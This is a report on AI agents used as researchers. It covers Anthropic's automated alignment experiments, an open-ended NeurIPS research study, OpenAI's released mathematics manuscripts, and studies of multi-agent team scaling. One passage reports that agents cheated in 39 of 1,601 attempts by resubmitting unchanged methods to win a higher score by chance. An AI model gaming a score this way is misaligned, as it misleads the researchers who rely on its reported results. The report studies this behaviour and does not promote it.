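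For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, but less than 30% in separate runs on flattery.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Nobody knows how they would have done with the same chance to experiment.

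Chen and colleagues also tested whether sharing results helped. When they removed the forum in a run on flattery, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, and the complete system's two scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the forum seemed to add, so this is weak evidence that the agents benefited from one another.

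The agents often had the same ideas, as expected of copies. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic training technique, but their scores still rose. When Chen and colleagues made agents reject ideas that were not novel enough, the winning method did much better on one type of failure in simulated conversations and worse on another. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

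Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to an online summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, at a cost of about $18,000, while the human researchers recovered 23%. The summary also says it was important to start the agents in different directions so that they did not all pursue the same idea. This second-hand account supports the earlier suggestion that copies should begin from different points.

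### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personalities that chatbots can adopt. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent could create other agents to help it, and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

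They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had still done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computer setups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents mainly lacked judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped these after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting hypotheses. The agent working on chatbot personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Kirgis and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions. It showed most of the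 same weaknesses, except that it spent its whole budget in about two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy slowly. The team acknowledges that its members' views could have affected the design. Stronger models may do better, but Chen and colleagues used the same model, so the tasks probably explain the different outcomes. Their agents received a score after every attempt, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

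### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is open-ended too, but a proof is either right or wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems that had long been open. OpenAI said that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its normal prices, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

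On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers a different problem, OpenAI published results on about one problem in eleven. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. At three hours per family, one copy working without a break would have needed more than six weeks for the published results alone, but many copies could have finished in a day. This is evidence that running many copies is useful, but not that copies benefit from working together, because they could tackle the problems separately.

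The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had spread to the other two, which relied on it. It also revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a computer-checked proof.

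Experts have read few of the manuscripts closely, so the low number of withdrawals is not a good measure of the error rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the rest. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would give a much better idea of its ability.

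People still have to confirm that the formal version of a computer-checked proof matches the written one. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding the proof took 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it took 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

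The model's contribution is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. At the end of October, the company claimed three more major results but kept the 1,147-page proof of one private while a committee of physicists considered what to do with it.

Checking could become the bottleneck in mathematics if proofs arrive faster than people can understand them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar problem in theoretical research. Within a few weeks, agents given no ideas by people produced notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimated would take them months to review. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a greater danger in research that lacks a clear test of success, where convincing work may contain errors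 that both people and agents miss.

### Do more agents do better work?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. Depending on the team, members worked separately, debated one another, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported. A team had the same total computing as a single agent, so each member could do less thinking. The changes in the table are relative. For example, the best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%.

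| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last, so the teams invented separate jobs, such as checking an inventory every member could already see. They used up their computing on messages about these jobs.

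Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less left to gain. This rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they checked in software and command-line work. But the statistical term behind the 45% figure became much less certain when they accounted for having only six kinds of task.

They also found that the number of reasoning steps a team needs grows faster than the team's size. A single agent took about 7 steps, and their fitted curve predicts 157 for a team of ten. They tested at most nine agents, using models from 2025 and a fixed budget, so the results apply best to companies with limited computing power.

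Other comparisons favour teams unfairly by giving them more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared once the single agent could answer several times and choose its most common answer. In one set of tests, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A vote on the answers the five gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made them less accurate.

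Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents have seen the same information, their messages cannot add any, although the extra thinking may still help. Agents should therefore gain most from one another when they know different things. This may be why the forum seemed to help Anthropic's agents, since it gave each of them the results of the others' experiments. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a study of robot research, every added agent came with its own robot to test ideas on, so larger groups had more equipment and could do more thinking, and they found a successful method much sooner.

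Larger groups that only discuss a problem have gained less. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of five agents did about as well after discussion as groups of three. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that research agents with a fixed amount of computing also stopped improving, whether they worked one step after another or in parallel.

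### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once in September 2026, far more than these experiments used. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It does not attribute any sustained doubling of the pace of progress to AI, although its engineers had estimated that AI quadrupled their own output.

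The 26% is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Even if the figure is accurate, the effect on the overall pace may be modest. If the 26% were a share of the time and that work had become instantaneous, the overall pace would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the pace would require AI to speed up much of the remaining work too.

Software developers have a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had taken about 36% of developers' time and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else. This estimate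 is rough, because some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed.
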